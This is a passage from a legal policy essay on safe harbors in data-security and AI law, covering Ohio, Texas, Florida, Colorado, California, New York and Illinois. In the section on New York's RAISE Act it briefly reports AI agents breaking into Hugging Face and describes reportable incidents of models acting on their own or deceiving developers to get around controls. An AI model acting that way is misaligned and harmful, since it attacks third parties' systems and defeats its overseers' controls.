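Counsel Stack, a legal research service, links two decisions to its copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, the section that creates the defense. In one of them, the Court of Claims of Ohio's *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), lottery players sued after hackers broke into the Ohio Lottery Commission's systems. They argued that by giving a defense to businesses with good security, the act implied a duty to have it. Judge David Cain rejected the argument because the act creates no right to sue, and he dismissed the players' other claims on different grounds.

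If the defendant had been a business with a qualifying program, the defense would have covered the players' four tort claims but not their claims for breach of an implied contract and for unjust enrichment. Lawyers in data-breach cases often add such claims, so a complete defense in tort may not end the lawsuit.

The other decision concerns CBIZ, which handled benefits for other companies' employees and lost some of their data in a cyberattack. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the negligence claim continue, which is the claim an Ohio defense fits best. But a company usually has to prove an affirmative defense with evidence, and a motion to dismiss comes before the evidence. The company then faces months of demands for documents about its security, which may be what it hoped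 to avoid.

Many cases end before or after that stage without a ruling on the defense. *GRSM Multi-State Team Secures Dismissal of Ohio Data Breach Class Action*, from Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, describes a class action over a 2024 attack on a rehabilitation charity. The plaintiffs lost because they lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown an injury that entitled them to sue. Such dismissals may become rarer. In *2025 Ohio 2604* (2025), the Ohio Court of Appeals revived a suit against a state agency, and Judge Cain relied on that decision to find that the lottery players had standing. Most of the cases that survive will probably settle. A company with a credible defense may pay less, but the parties rarely explain how they chose the amount.

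Breach rates wouldn't easily settle the question either. A company that serves customers in forty states usually runs one security program for all of them, so its security in Ohio would look much like its security elsewhere. Public counts include only the breaches that companies detect and report, and a framework that improves detection can make a company's record look worse. Insurers, customers and federal contracts also push companies toward the same frameworks. The Texas law may offer a cleaner test, because economists could compare companies just below 250 employees with those just above. But that law's benefit to companies is so small that economists would learn little about Ohio's stronger defense if they found no difference.

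### Payment-card certification

The major card companies require merchants and processors to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and an approved assessor checks the larger ones each year. An assessor certified Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, in April 2008, and hackers stole data on roughly 130 million cards from it that year. Target was certified in September 2013. By late November, thieves who had entered its network with a refrigeration contractor's credentials were collecting card numbers from its checkouts. They took about 40 million.

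These cases don't show that the standard is useless, since certified companies may suffer fewer breaches than others, and the ones that resist an attack don't make the news. The cases matter for safe harbors because they show a disagreement over what compliance means. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach, and Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors.

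Both the assessor and Visa could have been right. An assessor examines a sample of systems over a limited period, while investigators already know where security failed. In a network of thousands of machines, they will nearly always find some lapse. If a court examines compliance as closely as Visa did, almost no breached company will qualify for the safe harbor, and companies will stop trying to qualify. If it accepts the certificate, a company can let its security decay for the rest of the year and stay protected.

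Ohio's wording falls between the two. A business must have a program and follow it, but only has to conform "reasonably" to the framework, which leaves room for small lapses. Texas left that word out, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon expect plaintiffs to argue that only perfect compliance qualifies. For a frontier developer that releases new models every few months, a yearly certificate would become outdated much faster than it did for Target.

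### Florida's veto

Florida's legislature tried to go further than Ohio. Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 473* (2024) would have exempted a company from liability for a cybersecurity incident, in tort or otherwise, if the company gave the notices that state law requires and its program "substantially" aligned with a listed framework or a similar one. The company could have used its own internal assessment as evidence of alignment. The bill would also have applied to pending class actions that no court had yet certified. Protection from liability for past breaches can't encourage anyone to prevent them, so this part would only have benefited defendants.

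Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill on June 26, 2024 (Florida Governor's Office, *Governor Ron DeSantis Vetoes Four Bills*, 2024). In his letter, he objected that such broad protection for merely substantial compliance "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data" and could make Floridians' data less secure (reprinted in Radey, *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill*, 2024). He asked supporters to work out an alternative with the state's Cybersecurity Advisory Council. The bill's sponsor replied that full compliance "is nearly impossible" (Florida Trend, *Liability Protection*). West Virginia's governor, Jim Justice, vetoed a similar safe harbor the same year (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

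Experience with payment cards supports the sponsor's point about compliance, since nearly every large network has some flaw. But that point doesn't answer DeSantis's objection, which was that the bill would set a ceiling on security. It would have done so however strictly courts measured compliance. The remedy would be a more demanding standard or weaker protection from liability.

Florida's next attempt, the House of Representatives' *CS/HB 635* (2026), would have given companies only a presumption against liability, and only in class actions. Companies would have had to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and prepare a disaster recovery plan. The bill named version 2.0 of NIST's framework, which could have fixed the standard at that version, but another subsection would have required companies to adopt later revisions within a year.

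A separate provision would have imposed an actual ceiling by barring local governments from requiring stricter cybersecurity from their suppliers than the standards they adopted for themselves, unless other laws or industry rules called for it. Hemel argued for trusting industry practice on the grounds that customers can demand safety and pay for it. Under this provision, a city that wanted to pay for better security could not have required it. The bill died in committee on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 635* (2026).

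### Small companies

Supporters of these laws can answer DeSantis that many small companies do less than the minimum now, and that a business with no password policy has a lot to gain from adopting one. The Texas law's sponsor argued that criminals exploit small businesses' lack of resources, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. A company with fewer than 20 employees needs only "simplified requirements" such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 must do more, including the most basic group of CIS Controls, and one with 100 to 249 must meet a full framework.

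Suppose a hundred small companies each hold records on 2,000 people and have a 6% chance of a breach every year. They expose 12,000 people's records in an average year. If a safe harbor persuades them all to adopt basic protections that halve the risk, the figure falls to 6,000. A single large company with records on a million people and a 2% chance of a breach exposes 20,000 people's records in an average year. If the same safe harbor lets its security slip until the chance is 2.6%, it exposes 6,000 more, which cancels the gain from the small companies. This is the same problem as with developer E, and Texas avoided it by excluding large companies.

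It is less clear that small companies would respond. If a small business has a 6% chance of a breach, a 5% chance of being sued over it, and a likely cost of $200,000 if it is, a complete defense would save it at most $600 a year. Few owners would build and document a security program for that. The large company would almost certainly be sued after a breach, at a cost of $5 million, so the defense is worth about $100,000 a year to it, but it probably has a program already. As with Maine's doctors, the protection may be worth most to those who already do most of what it requires.

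Lawsuits against small companies are becoming more common, which strengthens the incentive to adopt a framework. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) describes recent class actions against small and midsize businesses, including some over breaches that affected relatively few people. A framework may also prevent enough losses to be worth adopting even without the legal benefit, in which case the law might help mainly by making owners aware of the framework.

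None of this helps much with frontier AI, because laws that apply only above a computing threshold cover a few large companies, none of which starts from almost nothing. The small-company argument is more relevant to the many businesses that build products on other companies' models.

### The inverse safe harbor

The Biden administration wanted legislation that would make software companies liable for insecure products while protecting those that developed them securely. In *Shields Up For Software*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023) proposed two lists. A developer that followed a listed best practice would be immune from liability for that aspect of its software. A developer that engaged in a listed worst practice would be automatically liable, a rule they call an inverse safe harbor. The ordinary standard of reasonable care would apply to all other practices.

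Their example of a worst practice is shipping software with a built-in administrator account whose password nobody can change. In a power plant, an attacker who learned the password could alter how the equipment runs. They see little danger in punishing such choices harshly, because no sensible developer has a reason to make them. Their list of worst practices would start with coding errors that experts agree are dangerous and grow as courts and the Federal Trade Commission identified more.

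An inverse safe harbor puts pressure on the worst companies without relaxing it on the best. In the earlier example of five developers, a rule making any developer that spends less than $20 million automatically liable would change only A's spending. A would spend $10 million more, and its expected harm would fall from $360 million to $180 million, lowering the industry's total from $810 million to $630 million. Convergence on the median lowered the total slightly further, to $600 million, but only when the five developers were equally dangerous. The inverse safe harbor reduces harm by $180 million even if E poses six times the risk, because it gives E no reason to cut back.

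Bambauer and Teplinsky want both lists, and they acknowledge that companies might do no more than the shield requires. Their main answer is to make its requirements strict enough that security would be strong even if no company exceeded them. They also suggest subsidies for extra precautions. Immunity would cover one issue at a time, so a company with good encryption could still be liable for a password that users can't change. They want the shield to require specific technical measures as well as procedures, because they think American rules concentrate on process and neglect whether the product is secure.

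The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update both lists every year after consulting industry, and could add worst practices quickly in an emergency. NIST's framework, by comparison, went six years between versions, though annual updates depend on an agency having enough staff and political support. Immunity would be available for existing code immediately, while automatic liability for old code would begin after three years, with waivers of up to two more. Developers could also report vulnerabilities to the agency confidentially, without fear that the reports would appear in a lawsuit. This would ease Ramakrishnan's concern about the legal risk of knowing about flaws, since a developer could tell the government about a flaw without hurting its defense in court.

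The method depends on experts agreeing about what is indefensible, and software security experts have learned this from decades of attacks. A comparable list for frontier AI would be short at first. It might include releasing a model that nobody had tested for the ability to write malware, or using a test environment with a known way to escape to run an agent that can attack other systems.

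## Colorado and Texas AI laws that point to the NIST framework

Colorado and Texas applied Ohio's method to AI by making NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, part of a legal defense. Colorado replaced its law in 2026 before anyone had enforced it. The Texas law has been in force since January 2026, but few of its protections depend on the framework. Neither state has yet produced evidence of how companies respond to such a clause, so this section relies mostly on the wording of the laws and the framework.

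### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that developed these systems and those that used them ("deployers") would have had to take reasonable care to protect people in Colorado from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination.

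The act gave companies a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care if they met its other requirements and any rules the attorney general added. Developers mainly had to tell their customers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for discrimination and what limitations they knew about. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and give people a way to appeal. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a developer had documented a serious bias and sold the system anyway.

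The act also had an affirmative defense for a company that broke the rules and then "discovers and cures" the violation. The company had to find the problem through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The text required both, though the drafters may have meant "or", since the act's section on deployers' risk programs listed the two documents as alternatives. A company could instead rely on another recognized framework if it was substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or stricter. Texas's data-security law has no such test for the "similar frameworks" it accepts.

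Following the framework was therefore not enough. If the attorney general found the violation first, a company with perfect records had no defense.

Both protections applied only in suits by the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. A rejected job applicant who sued under an older discrimination law would not have faced either one. Unlike Ohio's defense, which takes claims away from people harmed by a data breach, Colorado's protections limited only a new state power, so they posed little risk of lowering the existing standard of care.

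### Rewarding companies that find their own violations

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Colorado's act could have made this worse, because a deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had to tell the attorney general within ninety days. The defense made it less legally risky for a deployer to look for discrimination.

Suppose an employer already uses a tool that ranks job applicants, and there is a 20% chance that the tool discriminates. A careful test that goes beyond the yearly review the act required costs $100,000, and repairing a faulty tool costs $500,000. If the tool discriminates and the employer doesn't test it, the state has a 30% chance of finding out, in which case it imposes a $5 million penalty and makes the employer repair the tool. The table shows the employer's expected cost under three rules.

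| Rule | No careful test | Careful test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report, no defense | $330,000 | $1.2 million |
| Duty to report, with Colorado's 2024 defense | $330,000 | $200,000, plus the cost of following the frameworks |
| No penalty if the company repairs the tool after the state notifies it | $30,000 | $200,000 |

If an employer has a duty to report and no defense, testing a faulty tool and honestly reporting the result raises its chance of a penalty from 30% to 100%. The 2024 defense makes testing cheaper than not testing, as long as following the frameworks costs the employer less than $130,000. A large company that already has an ISO certificate might pay almost nothing extra, while a small one might decide that the defense isn't worth the money. Maine's safe harbor for doctors had the same problem.

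The act did not define a cure. Repairing the tool helps future applicants but not those it has already rejected, and a court might have asked for more than a repair.

### The replacement

Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reports that Colorado first postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, after strong criticism from industry. On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. According to the National Law Review, xAI argued, among other things, that the act would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the act denied equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. Both arguments were against the duty the act placed on companies rather than its safe harbor.

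Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case. Chung (2026) granted the request on April 27 in *Minute Order*. The order bars Weiser from investigating or taking enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until Colorado has adopted its final rules. The order also covers any replacement for the act passed in the same legislative session. Because all the parties agreed to the pause, the court did not have to decide whether the act was constitutional.

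Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes it as repealing the 2024 provisions and enacting new ones. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) omits the defense and the presumption of care, and does not mention NIST or ISO. It also omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk (2026) notes. Its main provisions start on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act appears to have remained law for the second half of 2026. Weiser had said he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented".

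The new law is mostly about notice. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain an adverse result within thirty days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company normally has sixty days after a warning to fix it.

This is close to the third rule in the table, although the new duties are much lighter. The old defense rewarded a company for finding a violation before the state did, while the new cure period lets it wait until the state notifies it. A company that knowingly breaks the law can lose the sixty-day cure period, so one that finds a problem and delays fixing it may be worse off than one that never looked. The cure provision expires in 2030. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many companies received a cure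 period and how many failed to use it, which should give researchers some figures.

The attorney general's department may warn only a few companies. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 to carry out the law, assuming it would need four-tenths of one extra employee. The department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least a year to comply.

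The replacement also provides, in two places, that complying with it is no defense under any other law, which puts Colorado near the ordinary rule for products. A person who suffers discrimination can still sue both the developer and the deployer under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the court divides responsibility according to fault.

### Texas's defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, mainly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as developing a system in order to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A system's worse effect on one group isn't enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. A merely careless developer will therefore rarely violate the act, even without a safe harbor.

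The Texas act nevertheless presumes that everyone "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Companies in Colorado had to qualify for that presumption, while companies in Texas get it automatically. The Texas presumption also has little application, because none of the chapter's prohibitions imposes a duty of reasonable care.

A separate provision protects a defendant from liability if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile (a supplement to the framework for systems that produce text, images and other content) or another recognized framework. Unlike Colorado, Texas does not require an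 alternative framework to be about as strict as the law itself.

Read literally, the Texas defense doesn't require a company to fix the violation it found, although a court would probably hesitate to excuse one that left the violation in place. A different section contains that requirement, giving every company sixty days after a warning to fix a violation, document the fix and change its policies. Most of the prohibitions require intent, so it is hard to see how a company could "discover" its own violation. The defense makes most sense for a large company whose managers learn that one team built something the others would never have allowed.

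Courts also have few chances to rule on the defense. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after sending a warning and waiting sixty days, during which a company can end the matter by fixing the problem. Penalties for a curable violation are $10,000 to $12,000, less than most companies would spend on a lawsuit. By December 2026 the act had been in force for eleven months, too little time to expect a ruling on the defense. Companies are more likely to use it first in private correspondence with the attorney general's office.

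### What the framework asks for

NIST published the framework in January 2023. It groups its recommendations under four headings, called functions, and divides them into 72 more specific outcomes.

The first function, govern, covers the organization as a whole. A company should have written policies on AI risk, trained staff, and executives who take responsibility for decisions. The map function is to describe a system's purpose, its users and the ways it could do harm. The measure function is to test for those harms, preferably with some testers who did not build the system. The manage function is to decide whether to go ahead, choose a response to each important risk and keep monitoring the system after release.

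The NIST framework calls for each organization to determine and document its own risk tolerance instead of setting one for all of them. It lists accepting a risk as a possible response, alongside reducing, avoiding or transferring it. The closest it comes to a limit is its advice to stop developing or deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until the organization can manage them, but it leaves the organization to decide when that advice applies.

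The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, is more specific. It names twelve risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and suggests more than 200 actions, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for passing either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system in which a company assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. The company can leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission. Compliance with the ISO standard is easier to prove in court because independent auditors can certify a company against it, while NIST doesn't certify companies. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

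Both states referred to the newest version of the NIST framework, and neither gave companies a year to catch up with changes, as Ohio does. Automatic updating was an odd choice for Colorado in particular, because its law against discrimination tied part of the defense it offered companies to a document the federal government controls. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and the federal government later went to court against Colorado's law.

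### Two developers and one framework

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes good code and worries that criminals will use it to write malware. Under govern, the developer puts a named executive in charge of the release decision. Under map, it lists malware as a likely misuse and sets its own tolerance of working malware in no more than 1% of test attempts. Under measure, testers from outside the development team make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 50, or 5%. Under manage, the developer delays the release and adds a filter, and the rate falls to 0.8% in a second round of testing. It then releases the model, records the remaining risk and monitors accounts for misuse.

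A second developer has an identical model, follows the same steps and gets the same 5%. But it set its tolerance at 20%, so it records the risk as acceptable and releases the model without a filter, sooner than the first developer and after spending less. If 10,000 criminals a year each make one attempt, the first model helps about 80 of them and the second about 500. Both developers named an executive, identified the misuse, tested for it with independent people, made a documented decision and monitored the results.

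A developer could go further and not test for malware at all. The framework allows for risks that organizations will not or cannot measure, and calls for them to document which ones. An expert witness could object that malware is easy to test for and that a 20% tolerance is not serious, since under the framework companies should consider the law and their industry's norms. A court might agree, especially where the clause requires "reasonable" conformity. But the objection would rest mostly on a judgment about reasonable care, which the safe harbor was supposed to make unnecessary.

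How much the second developer gains depends on the legal effect the clause gives to compliance. The first developer's filter would be strong evidence against the second in an ordinary negligence suit, but it would not matter if complying with NIST's framework were a complete defense. Colorado's law, as written in 2024, would also have required the second developer to find and cure its violation, so complying with the framework alone would not have been enough.

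### Process or outcome

NIST's framework is a process benchmark because it describes steps for a company to take, whereas an outcome benchmark would set a result to achieve, such as a 1% limit on a specified malware test.

Process benchmarks suit AI because products differ widely and change quickly. No single numerical limit could apply to both a tool that ranks job applicants and a model that writes code, and a limit chosen for this year's models could be irrelevant to next year's. Legislatures can also adopt process benchmarks before experts agree on limits. When Colorado passed its law, sixteen months after NIST published the framework, experts had not agreed on how to measure many of the risks.

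They also leave records. The second developer had to write down its 20% tolerance and which executive accepted it. Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general demand a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments, and the Texas attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and its list of known limitations.

The objection is that companies can produce compliance records without making their AI safer. A company can hire a consultant to write a risk policy and change nothing about its model, and the policy costs about the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Companies with better lawyers will produce records that reveal less. Companies certified under the payment card industry's data security standard, such as Target, have had serious breaches, although that standard was more specific than anything NIST has written about AI.

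An outcome benchmark would distinguish between the two developers and give a company credit for a cheap method that works, as Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommend. But developers would train their models to pass the specified test, and a developer that could reach 0.1% would get no legal credit for doing better than 1%.

The argument from records holds only if people can use the records against the company. If compliance is only evidence of care, they can question why the company chose a documented 20% tolerance, but if compliance is a complete defense, the same document protects the company. A process benchmark therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as a limit on what the law can demand.

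It also creates a different danger from the convergence on the median in the example of the five developers. NIST's framework sets no level of safety to converge on, so careless developers don't have to improve. Each can keep its current practices and qualify if it documents the level of risk it tolerates. A legislature could prevent this by protecting only companies whose stated tolerance is itself reasonable, but companies would then lose much of the certainty they wanted from the clause.

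## From California's SB 1047 to the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026

Colorado and Texas gave companies some legal protection for following NIST's documents. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on catastrophic risk that apply to frontier developers, but none of them gives a developer a defense when someone harmed by its model sues. These laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, while the bills that came before them would have required developers to keep the risk itself within reasonable limits.

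### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026.

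Until August 2024 the bill also required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that month replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent such a risk, which shifted the focus from the model's safety to the developer's conduct. Suppose the best available tests miss one dangerous ability in ten. A developer that ran all of them could show that it had taken care, but it might be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model was safe. Under the earlier wording it might have had to hold the model back until better tests existed.

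Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the amended duty was less new than the bill's opponents suggested. The main change was that the attorney general could enforce it, whereas ordinary negligence law depends on an injured person suing.

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider industry best practices, along with guidance from NIST and other standards bodies. A developer could have considered a practice and rejected it, so industry practice set neither a minimum nor a maximum for its precautions. A separate provision listed factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared in quality with those of developers with comparably powerful models. These factors were relevant but not conclusive.

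That is close to Hand's rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. In the earlier example of five developers, E's $60 million safeguard would have helped E in court and hurt the other four. None of them could have ended a case by pointing to the median.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

### California turns to disclosure

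After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law that autumn, without SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. A staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that does not prescribe any particular standards. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a short report on each model.

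To reduce opposition, lawmakers further loosened the bill by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

SB 53 also divides the work of updating oddly between the state and developers. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers. But each developer reviews its own framework, so it updates its own obligations.

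### New York's two versions

New York's law changed in the same direction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in 2026 legislators replaced its entire text with S. 8828, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The original bill, S. 6953, had more in common with SB 1047. The New York State Senate's S. 6953-A print barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also had to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models and in industry best practices, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The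 legislature passed a slightly later print, which kept the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

Under the yearly review, industry practice was a reason to improve. If most rivals adopted a better test, a developer had to consider whether its own protocol needed one. A developer could not rely on its rivals' inaction, because the ban on unreasonable risk applied whatever they did.

S. 8828 has no ban on release, and it drops the word "reasonable" from the definition of the safety plan. The old protocol had to specify "reasonable protections and procedures", whereas the new framework is any set of documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Due care now appears only in the opening findings, where the legislature expresses the hope that developers will take it in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Courts sometimes use findings to interpret a law, but findings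 impose no duty.

The incidents that developers must report also changed. Under S. 6953-A these included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of a technical control, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 would very probably have qualified. The amended law covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and otherwise only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could at least argue that the attack falls outside this. Near misses matter to later lawsuits because a developer that has reported one can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. (The reports themselves will be exempt from the state's public records law, though the state will publish anonymized summaries from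 2028.)

### The clause on industry-consensus best practices

The laws in California and New York both list ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects the model from theft. Another is how the developer goes about "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

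For each topic on the list, California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the topic. A developer that wrote a sentence saying it had studied NIST's framework and adopted the parts it found useful would have a fair chance of satisfying California's law, but a smaller chance of satisfying New York's. Neither state requires a developer to adopt any standard. The Assembly committee's analysis describes California's disclosures as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it does not.

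The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws, with a framework that also covers ten topics. The law firm lists only some of the topics, and the clause on standards isn't among them, but Illinois very probably has it too because its law follows the same template and has the same number of topics.

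| Bill | Duty concerning the risk itself | Role of industry practice | Outside audits | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer considers it; court may compare protocols | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| New York S. 6953-A, 2025 | No release at unreasonable risk | Yearly review takes account of it | Yearly | $10 million, then $30 million |
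| California SB 53, 2025 | Follow own framework | Developer describes how it incorporates it | None | $1 million |
| New York S. 8828, 2026 | Follow own framework | Developer describes how it incorporates it | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Follow own framework | Probably the same | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law doesn't define "industry consensus". A practice that all five developers in the earlier example follow must qualify, and one that only E follows can't. A practice that three follow is harder to classify, but "consensus" suggests more than a bare majority. If a legislature ever used the phrase in a real safe harbor, the benchmark would therefore be even lower than the median and rise more slowly, since one or two holdouts could keep a good practice from counting.

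New York's legislators knew they were copying existing industry practice. They wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. So the law brings the stragglers up to the industry's usual form of disclosure, but not up to its usual level of safeguards.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

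Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. In New York, the attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't, or one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Complying with New York's law doesn't shield a developer from liability. The law's duties add to those under other law and leave existing rights and remedies intact. Injured people get no new right to sue over violations, but they can still sue for negligence. A developer that had fully followed its framework could show this to the jury as evidence of care, which is the weakest of the four forms of protection. Colorado's 2026 law works the same way.

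This arrangement largely avoids the problem with ceilings. Developers D and E, who spend more than the median, keep whatever legal reasons they had for doing so. But it gives developers a reason to avoid specific commitments. Suppose E's framework commits it to four weeks of outside testing before each release, while C's commits it to outside testing "where appropriate". If both test for two weeks, E has broken the law and C has not, though they took the same care. E then has a reason to adopt C's wording when it next revises its framework.

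A developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and its reasons. It can therefore lower its standard, release a model and explain the change afterward, and nobody has to approve it.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. If every week of delay costs E $30 million in sales, skipping two weeks of promised testing saves it $60 million and risks a first penalty of at most $1 million. On those figures, the attorney general's fine wouldn't change E's decision, though bad publicity or the effect on a later negligence case might.

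### What a court could do with the frameworks

In that negligence case, published frameworks would give an injured person evidence that used to be hard to get, because a plaintiff suing one company has no easy access to its competitors' files. A lawyer could read on public websites, for example, that four developers promise to test new models for the ability to write malware and a fifth doesn't. That would help the lawyer meet the test in *Trimarco v. Klein*, because the fifth developer would find it hard to deny knowing what its main competitors had published. However, the law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks.

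The same documents help defendants. If all five frameworks describe the same test, a developer that ran it can easily prove that the test is customary. It could add that the legislature called the industry's consensus "best practices". I doubt that this second argument would carry much weight, because the statute only requires developers to describe how they incorporate those practices, and it expressly preserves existing remedies, including the right to argue that a whole industry has lagged.

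A developer that breaks its own framework faces more legal risk, though how much more is uncertain. Departing from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence, as in the Massachusetts case, while breaking a legal requirement can count for more, as with the Michigan utility's permit. A plaintiff would argue that New York made the framework a legal requirement by ordering developers to comply with it. The developer would answer that the legislature refused to let individuals sue over violations, and that a rule a company wrote for itself is nothing like a permit condition set by an agency. The developer's argument seems stronger to me, because otherwise two developers that behaved identically would face different legal standards depending on how much they had promised in their frameworks. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, developers would write even vaguer frameworks.

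### Compliance through an equivalent federal rule

New York's law has one clause that works like a safe harbor. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. If a developer tells the office that it will follow the designated federal rules, meeting them counts as meeting the state's reporting rules. The developer must still send New York a copy of every report.

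The clause is much narrower than the Texas presumption for products that meet federal standards. It covers only reporting, so it doesn't affect what safeguards a developer must have or what it owes to people it harms. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then misses a federal requirement also violates New York's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule is no longer equivalent, while nobody has a similar duty under the Texas presumption.

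The test still compares one government's rule with another's, so if New York's definition of an incident turns out to be too narrow, a federal rule with the same gap will pass.

California's emergency services office has a similar power to designate federal rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. An audit requirement would be strange in a clause about incident reports alone, so the Illinois version may cover more of the law. Under this condition, a federal regime without audits can't replace Illinois's rules unless Congress overrides them.

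### The Illinois audits

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires every large frontier developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance each year. A company that becomes a large developer later gets ninety days. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028.

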